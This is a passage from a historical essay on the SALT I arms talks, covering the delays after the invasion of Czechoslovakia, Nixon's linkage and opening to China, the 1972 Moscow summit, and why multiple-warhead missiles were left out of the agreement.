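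It is unclear which side moved first. Smith dated the first sign of a thaw to a speech that the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, gave at the UN on 26 April, a week before Dobrynin received Johnson's letter. The agency's history describes a similar speech by Kuznetsov on 20 May, after the letter.

Besides the growth of the Soviet missile force, two developments that spring made agreement easier. On 31 March Johnson stopped the bombing of most of North Vietnam, and peace talks opened in Paris in May. Meanwhile the two governments were trying to win votes at the UN for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many countries without nuclear weapons complained that they would have to give up the bomb while the superpowers gave up nothing. On 1 July, the day the treaty opened for signature, the superpowers announced talks on strategic arms, which gave them something to show these countries.

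Soviet leaders also considered using the timing of their replies as leverage. On 20 June the Politburo approved a reply to Washington about technical talks on peaceful nuclear explosions, but left open when to deliver it. According to *Protocol No. 86* (1968), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, it meant to use those talks to influence American policy on other issues, above all Vietnam and the Middle East. This tactic, known as linkage, is usually associated with Nixon and Kissinger. If the Politburo was willing to delay a reply on so minor a subject, it may well have done the same with strategic arms in 1967.

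### The cancelled summit

During the summer Johnson was planning arms talks and a summit with Kosygin. At a White House meeting in late July, Secretary of Defense Clark Clifford warned that the Soviet Union might intervene in Czechoslovakia, where a reforming communist government was under pressure from its allies. He advised Johnson not to rush into a summit. On 10 August Richard Helms briefed Johnson and Nixon at Johnson's ranch in Texas and told them that Czechoslovakia was "eased, not over", according to notes published by the Office of the Historian.

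On 18 August the Politburo approved a letter to Johnson (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Decisions of the Politburo of the Central Committee of the CPSU*, 1968). In the letter, Kosygin proposed that special delegations begin talks in Geneva on 30 September and suggested announcing the talks on 22 August (Kosygin, *Text of letter from Chairman of the USSR Council of Minister*, 1968). On 19 August the Soviet leaders invited Johnson to Leningrad in early October, and the White House prepared to announce the summit on 21 August.

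Warsaw Pact troops entered Czechoslovakia on the night of 20 August, two days before the date Soviet leaders had chosen for good news about arms control. They may have thought that Johnson would treat the two matters separately, or hoped that the talks would soften the American reaction.

Johnson postponed the announcement, and his government never formally answered Kosygin's proposal of 30 September. But he still wanted the summit. On 16 September his national security adviser, Walt Rostow, gave Dobrynin a short list of principles for an agreement, including a stable balance of deterrence and continuing discussion of strategic problems. The Soviet government accepted them with additions and said progress towards a settlement in Vietnam was highly desirable.

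American officials were more divided than Soviet ones appeared to be. Charles Bohlen, a Soviet specialist at the State Department, warned that a summit would look like forgiveness for the invasion and weaken NATO. The State Department did not start consulting the allies about the talks because the Joint Chiefs opposed it. On 17 October Adrian Fisher of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency urged Rusk to recommend opening talks at once. He predicted that a new administration would delay them for months, by which time new weapons might have made an agreement impossible. Rusk would not forward the advice to Johnson.

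After Nixon won the election in November, Rostow reported that Moscow was still "clearly ready to go". Washington was considering a meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 December. Clifford argued for going ahead because Nixon's team might not be ready for a year. Nixon declined Johnson's invitation to attend and let Moscow know that he "seriously objected". By 11 December the White House had lost interest and guessed that Moscow had too. A week later Kissinger told a Soviet embassy official that a summit before Nixon took office could only be propaganda to embarrass the new administration.

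### Nixon's review and linkage

Boris Sedov, a Soviet intelligence officer who was nominally a diplomat, returned on 2 January 1969. Kissinger told him that Nixon wanted more progress in Vietnam and the Middle East before committing to strategic arms talks. The record is in the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Union, January 1969–October 1970*.

Twelve days later Kissinger's aide Helmut Sonnenfeldt wrote a briefing paper that justified a delay on other grounds. He wrote that the new government needed to assess the strategic balance for itself and to consult its European allies properly, especially West Germany, and he suggested giving Moscow these reasons. Some allies did have complaints about the draft statement of principles for the talks, which the outgoing administration had shown them in January. They thought its language implied that the superpowers meant to run the world together.

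*National Security Study Memorandum 28* (Kissinger, 1969), issued on 6 March, 45 days after the inauguration, ordered a full study of possible American positions. A committee led by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had until 15 May to produce options and estimate the resulting balance of forces and likely Soviet reaction for each. Smith forwarded the finished report on 30 May.

The report's casualty estimates showed that the two countries were mutually vulnerable. If the Soviet Union struck first in mid-1970, about 100 million Americans and 120 million Soviet citizens would die. If the United States struck first, the figures would be 110 million and 100 million. It also included several packages of limits, one very similar to the proposal Johnson's officials had agreed on in August 1968.

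The White House was not satisfied with the options. On 23 May Kissinger (1969), in *Analysis of Strategic Arms Limitation Proposals*, told Nixon that one of his staff had tentatively calculated that the most comprehensive option, a ban on both MIRVs and ABMs, would improve Soviet retaliation by more than 70 percent while leaving American retaliation unchanged.

On 11 June, twelve days after Smith forwarded the report, Secretary of State Rogers told Dobrynin that the United States could begin talks on 30 or 31 July. Because there had been no settlement in Vietnam or the Middle East, the review seems to have determined the date of the offer, although linkage may have made the White House less inclined to hurry. The State Department had been pushing for talks. In early May Thompson, on Rogers's instructions, had told Dobrynin that Rogers hoped to discuss a date within days, and Kissinger pointed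 out to Nixon that the president had not yet decided how to proceed.

Kissinger still used linkage, but applied it to other things. In a separate meeting with Dobrynin on 11 June, he said that a very large improvement in relations, and any summit, depended on ending the Vietnam War (Kissinger (1969), in *Memorandum of Conversation with Ambassador Dobrynin*). When Dobrynin remarked that the Americans always seemed to link things, Kissinger replied that a student of Marxism must believe in objective factors.

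### Who caused the 15 months of delay?

From the invasion to the opening in Helsinki was 454 days, or three days short of 15 months.

| Period | Days | Whose move it was | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August – 5 November 1968 | 77 | Washington | Johnson shelves the talks, then seeks a summit |
| 5 November 1968 – 20 January 1969 | 76 | Washington | Nixon objects to a summit |
| 20 January – 11 June 1969 | 142 | Washington | Nixon's review |
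| 11 June – 20 October 1969 | 131 | Moscow | No answer to Rogers's offer |
| 20 October – 17 November 1969 | 28 | Both | Final arrangements |

Washington accounts for nearly ten months of the delay and Moscow for a little over four. Moscow could also fairly be blamed for the first 77 days, since it had invaded Czechoslovakia. But the invasion does not explain the delay after November, when Johnson was ready to meet Kosygin and Nixon was not. The invasion probably delayed the talks directly by two or three months. It also pushed them past the American election, and the change of president delayed them by about seven more.

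The reasons for the Soviet silence in the summer of 1969 are uncertain. The Office of the Historian's *Establishment of the Kissinger–Dobrynin Channel; Dialogue on the Middle East* reports that in early May Dobrynin told Thompson that the American delay, and accusations that the Soviet Union was building a first-strike force, had caused great suspicion in Moscow. He said Soviet leaders also disliked reports in the American press that economic trouble made them eager for talks, and had ordered him not to raise the subject. If he was right, Moscow's four-month delay was partly a reaction to Washington's ten-month delay. Yet on 11 June, by Kissinger's account, Dobrynin praised the administration for its deliberate pace and said the Soviet Union preferred dealing with careful planners. Moscow may also have been waiting for the Senate's vote on Safeguard on 6 August, which could have stopped the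 American missile defence without any Soviet concession, though it then took another ten weeks to reply.

The choice of city was not the problem. Rogers had mentioned Vienna and Helsinki as alternatives to Geneva. According to the Office of the Historian, Smith had ranked Helsinki last and thought it unsuitable for winter negotiations. Nixon told Dobrynin in October that he preferred Vienna, and the ambassador replied that the choice made little difference to Moscow, according to the State Department's record.

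Washington was not really ready for talks in July 1969. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* shows that officials were still arguing in the second half of June over a proposal to freeze all strategic deployments. General Royal Allison, for the Joint Chiefs, objected that controlling technology was neither feasible nor desirable. Smith replied that arms control made no sense without it, and complained that the government had no clear view on the point. The White House set up its main committee on the talks, the Verification Panel, only in July, according to the Office of the Historian's *Sources*. If Moscow had accepted at once, the Americans might have had to ask for more time, so both governments may share responsibility for some of the months of delay blamed on Moscow.

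The delay caused by the invasion and the change of president is better measured from 30 September 1968, when the talks were due to begin. It lasted 413 days (about 13½ months), or about 4 percent of the 321 months between Hiroshima and the Moscow signing.

### Did the Vietnam War hold up the talks?

Soviet officials said repeatedly that the Vietnam War delayed arms talks. At the Glassboro summit, Kosygin linked progress to Vietnam and the Middle East. Dobrynin later told Kohler that Moscow had no fixed policy toward the United States and would keep relations "low key" while the war lasted. The timing offers some support for this explanation, since Moscow agreed to talks within three months of the partial bombing halt.

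But Moscow concluded the Outer Space Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty during the war, so anger over Vietnam did not rule out nuclear agreements with Washington. Those treaties were much easier to accept. One banned nuclear weapons from orbit and from celestial bodies, where neither country had placed any. The other barred countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, and Moscow especially wanted to keep them from West Germany. Limits on strategic arms, by contrast, would have interfered with the largest missile programme the Soviet Union had ever undertaken.

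The idea of a "controlled" freeze fits both facts. The war made it politically harder for Moscow to deal with Washington, so it did so only when it had a strong reason. It had one for each treaty in 1966–68, but apparently not for strategic arms talks until the middle of 1968. Vietnam can therefore explain some hesitation, but only because the Soviet government did not yet want the talks very much.

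The Vietnam War and the invasion of Czechoslovakia explain only a small part of the 321-month wait. Almost 41 months passed between the air strikes of February 1965 and Moscow's acceptance of talks in June 1968. Even if Vietnam caused that entire delay, adding the 15 months after the invasion brings the total to about 56 months, or roughly a sixth of the wait. The true share must be well below that, because Washington proposed no bilateral talks for nearly two of those years and the Soviet Union was also using the time to catch up in missiles.

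### If the talks had opened on 30 September 1968

The American government was better prepared in September 1968 than it would be the following summer. It had agreed on a basic proposal, instructions for its delegation and an opening statement. Johnson's proposal would have frozen the number of medium-range and intercontinental missile launchers and banned mobile land-based missiles, but it left out aircraft and MIRVs. Officials were still arguing about how to limit ABM radars and how to make sure that a Soviet anti-aircraft system, which they called Tallinn, could not stop missiles. They also had not consulted the allies.

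The Soviet position was much less detailed. Dobrynin, who had seen it, told Thompson that it set out general principles and objectives without specifics. The Politburo intended to add those once the delegation had found out what the Americans wanted. He explained that Nixon liked to choose among options, whereas the Politburo normally approved or rejected the papers put before it. Soviet diplomats could have attended the opening session, but they had no specific terms for an agreement.

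Moscow would almost certainly have rejected Johnson's terms, which would have left it behind in submarine missiles and bombers. By Smith's estimates, the Soviet Union still had between 436 and 546 ICBM and submarine launchers under construction in mid-1969, so an immediate halt would have required a large sacrifice. Moscow had also just ordered the design of a new nationwide missile defence and was unlikely to accept a limit on ABM launchers. Even the Pentagon thought Soviet leaders might see the American proposal as a threat to their ability to retaliate.

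Johnson would have had 112 days to resolve all this before leaving office, and Nixon would probably have ordered a review anyway. An early start could still have helped, because the delegations might have dealt sooner with the question of which weapons were strategic, and Nixon might have found it awkward to suspend talks already under way. The lost year may have mattered most for MIRVs, which the United States was just beginning to test.

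If the talks had begun on time and taken just as long, Nixon and Brezhnev would have signed in April 1971 instead of 1972. The postponement delayed the agreement by no more than that, and probably by less, because Soviet engineers would still not have given up on a nationwide defence until the winter of 1969–70, and the Soviet Union would still have needed until about 1971 to match the United States in missiles.

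## China and the timing of the 1972 summit

The two superpowers announced their understanding on missiles and missile defences eight weeks before Nixon revealed, on 15 July 1971, that he would visit China. He went in February 1972 and signed SALT I in Moscow that May. The opening to Beijing probably helped to bring about the Moscow summit, and perhaps to save it, but Soviet leaders had already accepted the outline of the agreement. The dates therefore support a weaker claim than the popular account, in which the opening alarmed Soviet leaders so much that they came to terms with Washington.

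### The quarrel between Moscow and Beijing

The Soviet Union and China became allies in 1950 but fell out from the late 1950s over communist doctrine, leadership of the communist world and how far to cooperate with the United States. Historians call this quarrel the Sino-Soviet split. In 1959 Moscow stopped helping China build a nuclear weapon, and China tested its own in October 1964.

At first the split with China made Moscow warier of dealing with Washington. In February 1965, according to the Office of the Historian, the State Department's planners argued that the new Soviet leaders were competing with China for the loyalty of militant communist parties and would sacrifice better relations with the United States if necessary. Ambassador Kohler thought this rivalry had forced Moscow into a more active role in Vietnam. An arms agreement signed while American aircraft were bombing a communist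 country would have helped Beijing accuse Soviet leaders of betrayal. In November the CIA expected US-Soviet relations to stay cool as long as Moscow's position on Vietnam won it support among communists. These were American guesses about Soviet motives, but they give one reason the war mattered so much to Moscow.

In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River, on their border, and they clashed again that summer. This gave Soviet leaders a reason to ease tensions with the United States, since they might otherwise face two hostile powers at once. But the fighting began eight months after Moscow had agreed to arms talks, so it cannot explain that decision. It may even have delayed the talks by occupying Soviet leaders' attention. Moscow did not answer Washington's June offer of a date until 20 October 1969, the day Soviet and Chinese negotiators began border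 talks in Beijing, though the timing could be a coincidence.

### Triangular diplomacy

In triangular diplomacy, one of three powers exploits a quarrel between the other two by improving its relations with both. Each rival then offers concessions because it fears facing the other two alone. The method works only if the rivals distrust each other more than they distrust the third power, and if each can see that the third power could align with its rival instead.

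Within days of his inauguration, Nixon ordered officials to give "every encouragement" to speculation that he wanted better relations with Beijing, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Vol. XVII, China, 1969-1972*. *The New Balance in Asia*, a chapter of the book *Three and a Half Powers*, describes Nixon as being in no hurry to seek détente with Moscow, partly because he wanted to approach China first. Garrity and Mahan discuss a tape from the spring of 1971 on which Kissinger told Nixon that "we can whipsaw the two of them if we play it boldly".

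In *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger recalls that four former ambassadors, including Kohler and Thompson, warned Nixon that an opening to China risked war with the Soviet Union. A frightened Soviet government might have built more missiles instead of agreeing to limit them.

The Nixon Foundation, which promotes the former president's legacy, claims that his diplomacy with China quickly made Soviet leaders worried and eager for a summit. Testing this claim requires knowing what Moscow wanted before the opening to China.

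### Moscow's approach of 1970

The Soviet government had already tried to use the arms talks against China. In Vienna on 30 April 1970, according to Smith's *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation*, Semenov raised the danger of war through a "provocative attack by a third party". In such an attack, a third country might fire a missile at one superpower in the hope that the target would blame the other. Semenov's only concrete suggestion was to restrict where missile submarines could patrol.

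In the summer of 1970, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, slipped his American counterpart, Gerard Smith, a note at a concert. Kissinger told Dobrynin on 9 July that the note seemed almost to propose an alliance against countries that committed provocative acts. According to the State Department's published record, Dobrynin replied that the delegation in Vienna had drafted the wording and that he had had doubts about it. He said Moscow would drop the clause if the Americans objected, but he still described an agreement on provocative attack as the main political point for the Soviet Union.

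The Soviets also had China in mind when they considered missile defence. In June 1970 Kissinger told Nixon that the Soviets understood a limited agreement as one restricting ABMs to defence against third countries, a purpose similar to the one Washington had given for Sentinel. Nixon wrote "very significant! China" beside the sentence, according to the notes in the Office of the Historian's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*.

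Kissinger declined the pact but used Moscow's interest in it to press for high-level talks. According to the record of 9 July, he said that so political a matter did not belong in SALT and that the two governments should handle it at a higher level, then reminded Dobrynin of his own earlier proposal for such talks. The Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Study on US Soviet Summits, 1972-79* (1985), a classified history by State Department historians who did not have the White House files, gives a more abrupt account, in which Nixon promptly rejected the approach.

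Moscow kept negotiating after Washington refused, which suggests that it did not want SALT mainly as a front against Beijing. The following February, it agreed in principle to link limits on ABMs with a freeze on missiles. Even so, in June 1973, more than a year after SALT I, Brezhnev tried to draw Nixon into an implied alliance against China and failed again.

China's small nuclear force also made a two-power agreement easier, because a larger one would have made both superpowers more reluctant to limit their own. In Moscow on 23 May 1972, Nixon and Kosygin agreed that it was best to limit nuclear arms while no other country posed a serious nuclear threat. Nixon named China and Japan as countries that might pose one later.

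### What the dates show

| Date | China | Superpower relations |
|---|---|---|
| February 1971 | | The Politburo agrees in principle to link an ABM treaty with a missile freeze |
| April 1971 | An American table tennis team visits China | Moscow accepts the basic terms |
| 20 May 1971 | | The two governments announce their understanding |
| 8 June 1971 | | Kissinger demands an answer about a summit by the end of the month |
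| 9–11 July 1971 | Kissinger secretly visits Beijing | |
| 15 July 1971 | Nixon announces that he will go to China | |
| August 1971 | | Brezhnev invites Nixon, and they settle on 22 May 1972 |
| 21–28 February 1972 | Nixon visits China | |
| 20–24 April 1972 | | Kissinger visits Moscow, and Brezhnev accepts a five-year freeze |
| 22–30 May 1972 | | Nixon visits the Soviet Union |

Kissinger's trip to Beijing could not have produced the understanding of 20 May, because he had not yet gone and Moscow did not know that he would. The Politburo had agreed in principle by 10 February, two months before the table tennis players' visit in April, which might have led Soviet leaders to guess what would follow. The triangular explanation does have some support from Nixon, who thought, as Garrity and Mahan report, that civilian leaders in Moscow wanted détente because of economic trouble and "the Chinese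 problem".

Soviet evidence of alarm from these years is also surprisingly hard to find. Kissinger, who read Dobrynin's reports decades later, noticed that between 1969 and 1971 they mention China less often than his own records of the same conversations, and with little of the anxiety he remembered. He suggests that Dobrynin may have reported on China through a separate channel. That is possible, but these reports were important. Gromyko sent at least one of them, *Memorandum of conversation of the Ambassador of the USSR A.F. Dobrynin* (Dobrynin, 1969), to the whole Politburo. Much of the evidence that China frightened Moscow in this period therefore comes from Kissinger, who wanted Moscow to fear China.

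### Fixing the summit

The case that China influenced the summit's timing is much stronger after July 1971. Kissinger had been trying to arrange a summit since April 1970. Dobrynin stalled by raising the Middle East, Southeast Asia and a European security conference, and in December 1970 Kissinger complained to him that one proposal had gone unanswered for six weeks, according to the State Department. In June 1971 Dobrynin was still making a summit depend on progress over Berlin. After Nixon's announcement about China, by Kissinger's account, Dobrynin was "almost beside himself with protestations of goodwill". Nixon wrote to Brezhnev on 6 August without mentioning a summit, and Brezhnev replied with an invitation within seven weeks of the announcement.

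Two insiders later gave China much of the credit for the summit. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who helped prepare it and later defected, wrote that Moscow wanted the summit at least as much as Washington did, partly because of China. He also wrote that younger Soviet commanders saw arms limits as a way to save money and gain time to catch up in technology. Kissinger's aide Sonnenfeldt doubted the point about money, since Soviet arms spending never levelled off, but agreed that China had been supremely important in hastening the summit.

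Negotiations over Berlin make China's effect on the summit's timing less certain. Moscow had made an agreement on access to the city a condition for a summit, and that condition was close to being met in August 1971. The four powers that controlled Berlin concluded the agreement in September. The invitation might have come that autumn without China, though probably with more haggling.

The opening to China also did not make the signing any earlier than Washington had originally hoped. Early in 1971 Kissinger wanted a summit that autumn. By July he and Nixon preferred to visit Beijing first, which they could do because the Soviets had not yet answered. Kissinger later thought the delay was fortunate because the United States would not have been ready sooner. The arms negotiators were not ready either.

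### The concessions of 1972

Setting a summit date gave the two governments a deadline for an arms agreement. In October 1971 Kissinger told White House officials that the leaders would expect an agreement by the summit, according to *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XIV*. In January 1972 Dobrynin said the Kremlin was "eager" to sign agreements on both arms and trade at the summit.

Moscow then made concessions on the missile freeze. It had wanted the freeze to last 18 months, while Washington wanted five years. Moscow had moved to three years by late March, and in April Brezhnev accepted five and agreed to include submarine missiles. These concessions came during or after the winter in which Nixon visited China, so Soviet fear of isolation may have contributed.

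Washington made concessions on submarines, however. Kissinger first suggested 41 missile submarines for each side. In mid-March he raised the possibility of about 55 for the Soviet Union if Moscow retired old land-based missiles in exchange. Dobrynin was suspicious of so generous an offer and said, "There must be some angle." The following month Brezhnev proposed 62 submarines for the Soviet Union and 41 for the United States, and Nixon accepted the approach. One would expect Moscow to have made most of the concessions if China had put it under heavy pressure, so the bargaining fits better with a deadline that mattered to both governments.

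### Why Moscow kept the summit after Haiphong

At the end of March 1972, North Vietnam launched a large offensive in the South with Soviet weapons. Nixon wrote that he intended to cancel the summit unless the situation improved by 15 May or Moscow promised to help end the war. Kissinger expected heavier bombing of the North to make the Soviets cancel, and he proposed that Washington cancel first to avoid the humiliation. John Connally, the Treasury secretary, persuaded both men that whichever side cancelled would take the blame.

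On 8 May, two weeks before he was due in Moscow, Nixon announced that the United States would bomb Hanoi and Haiphong and mine Haiphong's harbour. Three days later he met the Soviet minister of foreign trade, who made it clear that the summit was still on.

Kissinger gives two reasons for Moscow's decision not to cancel the summit. Moscow needed a summit of its own to balance the one in Beijing, and it did not want to endanger its treaty with West Germany, which the parliament in Bonn had yet to approve. The treaty was central to Soviet policy in Europe because it accepted the borders drawn after the Second World War, and a crisis in early May might have lost it the few votes it needed. But the West German lower house approved the treaty on 17 May, five days before Nixon arrived. Moscow kept to the summit even then, when it could still have cancelled, though very awkwardly.

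Trade gave Moscow another reason not to cancel the summit. The American agenda included grain sales, lower tariffs on Soviet goods and help with developing Siberian gas. Kissinger had held these back as rewards for good behaviour elsewhere, so Moscow had received almost none of them and would have lost the chance to get them by cancelling. The arms agreements were a further reason, since the ABM Treaty was nearly finished and Soviet leaders greatly valued the statement of equality that would accompany it.

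Nobody has shown which of these reasons was decisive. Shevchenko claimed that Soviet leaders never seriously considered cancelling the summit, but he was not in the Politburo. Brezhnev told Nixon on 22 May that going ahead had not been easy, though he had reason to say so whether or not it was true. Kissinger was later confident that China had left Moscow no choice, but he can hardly have been sure of this in early May, when he expected Moscow to cancel.

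Cancelling the summit would probably have delayed SALT I rather than prevented it, because both governments would still have had their other reasons to sign. China's influence on Moscow in May 1972 may therefore have prevented a delay of perhaps some months, which is short compared with the 321 months that had passed since Hiroshima.

### Nixon's election

Nixon faced re-election in November 1972, which gave him his own reason to sign that spring. He first became keen on a summit in April 1970, when his invasion of Cambodia made him unpopular and he hoped that a dramatic peace move would placate the protesters. A year later he worried about attacks from Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely opponent, over the lack of progress in SALT, and he often recalled how much credit Kennedy had won for the test ban. He sometimes played down the value of an agreement to his staff, but told his chief of staff,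 H. R. Haldeman, that it was "enormously important".

According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Paul Nitze, the Pentagon's representative on the SALT delegation, Nixon and Kissinger did not care about the details of an agreement so long as they had one before the campaign. Nitze feared that Soviet leaders, who followed American politics closely, would wait for concessions.

This is too strong. Nixon could probably have had an agreement on missile defences alone much earlier, since Dobrynin was asking for one in July 1970, but Nixon held out for limits on Soviet missiles. In May 1971 Kissinger thought a summit was worth holding for domestic reasons even without an arms agreement, but Nixon insisted on an agreement. In May 1972 Nixon risked losing the summit rather than accept defeat in Vietnam, although a defeat would also have hurt him with voters.

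The election explains Nixon's hurry in the last months better than it explains the terms he had held out for since 1970. It also made him want the credit for himself, so he kept Smith and the American delegation in Helsinki while he and Kissinger bargained in Moscow. On the evening of 23 May Brezhnev accepted an American proposal that each country's two ABM sites be at least 1,500 kilometres apart. He did not know that the delegations in Helsinki had already settled on 1,300.

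## Why multiple-warhead missiles were left out

Nixon held out for limits on Soviet missiles, but he never seriously sought a limit on how many warheads a missile could carry. SALT I froze launchers while the United States was fitting its missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs), and during the 1970s both countries added thousands of warheads without breaking the agreement. American officials had predicted this in 1969. Nixon and Kissinger kept MIRVs mainly because they wanted an American lead, and by 1972 they also needed that lead to justify a freeze that allowed the Soviet Union more launchers.

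### How MIRVs upset a freeze on launchers

A missile with MIRVs carries its warheads on a small stage. After the main rocket burns out, this stage adjusts its course and releases the warheads one at a time, each on its own path to a target. An older and simpler design, the multiple re-entry vehicle (MRV), scatters its warheads around a single target. Three MRVs can do more damage to a city than one warhead, but they cannot attack three separate silos.

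When each missile carries one warhead, a freeze on launchers also limits warheads, and a first strike is unattractive. Suppose a warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying a silo. An attacker who fires one missile at each silo destroys 0.8 missiles for each one fired, and so loses missiles faster than its enemy does. Aiming two warheads at each silo raises the chance of destroying it to 96 percent, because both fail only 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2).

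| Warheads per missile | Warheads aimed at each silo | Silos attacked per missile | Chance of destroying each silo | Missiles destroyed per missile spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 96% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 96% | 1.44 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 96% | 3.84 |

If two countries each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles and one fires all of its missiles at the other's silos, the victim still has about 200 missiles and the attacker has none. With three warheads per missile, the attacker needs only 667 missiles to aim two warheads at every silo. The victim is left with about 40 missiles and the attacker with 333. Multiple warheads therefore give each country a reason to fire first in a crisis, even if neither adds a launcher.

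These figures assume that warheads fail independently, which overstates the attacker's chances, because a missile that fails at launch takes all its warheads with it. The result also depends on accuracy, since in this example a three-warhead missile destroys more than one enemy missile only if each warhead has better than about a 42 percent chance of destroying a silo. The victim's submarines would also survive to retaliate, so MIRVs threatened land-based missiles more than they threatened mutual vulnerability.

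Large missiles gained the most from multiple warheads. In 1969 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency predicted that the Soviet SS-9 could carry eight warheads by 1978 (Kieninger, 2016, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*). With two warheads aimed at each silo, 264 of these missiles could have attacked all 1,054 American ICBMs, and the agency expected Moscow to have 400.

### From the first test to the Senate vote

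Johnson authorised the American MIRV programme in January 1965. Two years later State Department experts proposed a ban on testing any new weapons, which would have covered MIRVs without naming them, but the Joint Chiefs insisted on inspectors. The first MIRV test took place on 16 August 1968, four days before the invasion of Czechoslovakia stopped the planned talks.

Test flights were easier to watch than the warheads inside a missile, so the best way to stop multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) was to stop the tests before either side had finished them. Senator Edmund Muskie made this argument, according to the Congressional Record. But time was short. By June 1969, Kieninger reports, the United States had flown seven Minuteman tests and scheduled 21 more for the following twelve months.

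In April 1969 Senator Edward Brooke, a Massachusetts Republican, urged Nixon to propose an immediate mutual halt to MIRV testing, and more than forty senators supported the idea that summer. Kissinger advised Nixon that a moratorium would "tie your hand". Gerard Smith then proposed a broader agreement, which he called "Stop Where We Are", that would freeze missile launchers and ban ABMs and MIRVs. He warned that if an agreement left some weapons unrestricted, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

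Smith had some unexpected support. Kissinger's aide Sonnenfeldt found the proposal "intriguing", and Laird acknowledged in June that a MIRV ban was in the American interest, but opposed one by September. The Joint Chiefs objected that a moratorium required trust in an unpredictable adversary. Nixon would not let Smith put the proposal to Moscow. He also forbade the delegation to raise MIRVs when the talks opened in Helsinki that November, and the Soviet delegates did not raise them either. Smith thought they might have been waiting for Congress to force the Americans to raise the subject.

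On 27 March 1970 Nixon ordered his officials to prepare four options for the next round of talks. Only one of the four, listed in the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 49* (1970), would have banned MIRVs. The Senate was much keener on a halt. In April it voted 72 to 6 for Brooke's non-binding resolution asking Nixon to propose that both countries immediately suspend work on strategic weapons. Sources differ on the wording. In the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* the suspension applies to "further development", which would have included testing, while Kissinger's memoirs have "deployment".

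### The two proposals at Vienna

When the talks resumed in Vienna that month, each side proposed a MIRV ban.

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| Inspectors on the ground | Required | None |

Each proposal suited the government that made it. The United States had nearly finished its tests, so its terms would have let it stockpile a proven weapon that the Soviet Union could not legally develop. The Soviet terms would have let Moscow keep testing until it caught up, while preventing the United States from deploying its MIRVs. Dobrynin recalled that Kissinger privately teased him about how clever it was to suggest banning something the Americans had and the Soviets did not.

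The American proposal also included conditions that had little to do with warheads. According to Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), Washington wanted inspections at Soviet anti-aircraft missile sites, limits on improving those missiles, and the dismantling of early-warning radars.

The United States began deploying MIRVs in June 1970, two months after the Senate vote. By the end of the Vienna round, it had dropped MIRVs from its proposals.

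The Soviet delegation renewed its offer in Helsinki on 13 November. A committee of outside advisers chaired by John McCloy, a lawyer and former diplomat, told Nixon on 1 December that this might be the last chance to stop Soviet MIRVs. In its letter, published by the National Security Archive, the committee noted that Washington had never offered a testing ban that did not require inspectors, or answered the Soviet proposal to ban production. The committee considered inspectors of "very doubtful value" for checking a ban. It suggested a temporary standstill, in which Moscow would stop flight tests and Washington would partly hold back its own MIRVs during negotiations.

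Kissinger replied on 24 December that he doubted Moscow was serious. He said the Soviet delegates had been "extremely coy" whenever the Americans probed, and that the Soviet programme had advanced. The committee had also suspected from recent SS-9 flights that Soviet MIRV tests were beginning. But Kieninger dates the start of those tests to the summer of 1973. If he is right, a ban on flight tests could have stopped the Soviet programme at any point during the SALT I negotiations.

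### Why Washington kept its MIRVs

American officials originally justified MIRVs as insurance against Soviet missile defences. Spiers (1970), in *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, a State Department memorandum of 13 March, accepts this reasoning if the Soviets had many ABMs, but argues that the United States would not need MIRVs to penetrate the defences if they had few or none. Even if each of the 64 interceptors around Moscow had stopped a warhead, over 1,600 of the 1,710 American missiles could have got through with one warhead each, at least if the United States fired first.

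The worry about anti-aircraft missiles was better founded. If the Soviet Union secretly turned thousands of them into ABMs, a small American force that had survived a first strike might not get through. McCloy's committee concluded that limits on upgrading the missiles could make this risk very low. Spiers thought the main danger was the large radars that even a thin nationwide defence would need. He therefore warned that the United States might have to choose between a MIRV ban and its own missile defence against China.

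The case for MIRVs as insurance against Soviet ABMs became much weaker once the Soviets accepted a limit of defending only the capitals. Yet in July 1970 Deputy Secretary of Defense David Packard wrote that the Pentagon could justify its MIRVs to Congress more easily if the Soviets kept a defence around Moscow. By then he was using the Soviet ABMs to protect the American programme, which suggests that the Pentagon also wanted MIRVs for other reasons.

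One reason MIRVs were left out was that they were cheap. The Soviet Union was adding 200–300 missiles a year, including those on submarines, and MIRVs let the United States offset them with more warheads without paying for new silos. The Joint Chiefs also wanted to cover more targets. Military demand made a ban politically difficult, and Nixon had little wish to overrule the military anyway. In October 1969 he told Kissinger that MIRVs were the one issue "we really want to hold the line on".

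That May, Kissinger had told him that a MIRV ban would weaken American retaliation by leaving fewer warheads on the missiles that survived a Soviet first strike, according to the National Security Archive. This is true only while the Soviet Union has no MIRVs of its own. In the example above, 200 missiles with 200 warheads survive an attack if neither country has MIRVs, but only 40 missiles with 120 warheads survive if both do. Kissinger's argument therefore assumed that the United States would keep its lead in MIRVs.

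Only some kinds of ban were hard to verify. Spiers judged that checking a ban on deployment alone would require random inspections of warheads on missiles in their silos, which Moscow would almost certainly refuse. He thought a ban on flight tests could be verified if it also covered simpler multiple warheads and limited missile tests to announced flights on agreed ranges. The Pentagon disagreed because it thought Soviet tests had already gone too far.

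The White House defended its record in *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which Kissinger's office wrote for the Moscow summit. According to the notes, Washington wanted to ban testing and deployment, "essentially the most verifiable activities", while Moscow wanted to ban production and deployment, which were "essentially unverifiable". The notes therefore describe deployment as both verifiable and unverifiable. They are right that satellites could not check production, but they do not explain why a ban on testing needed inspectors.

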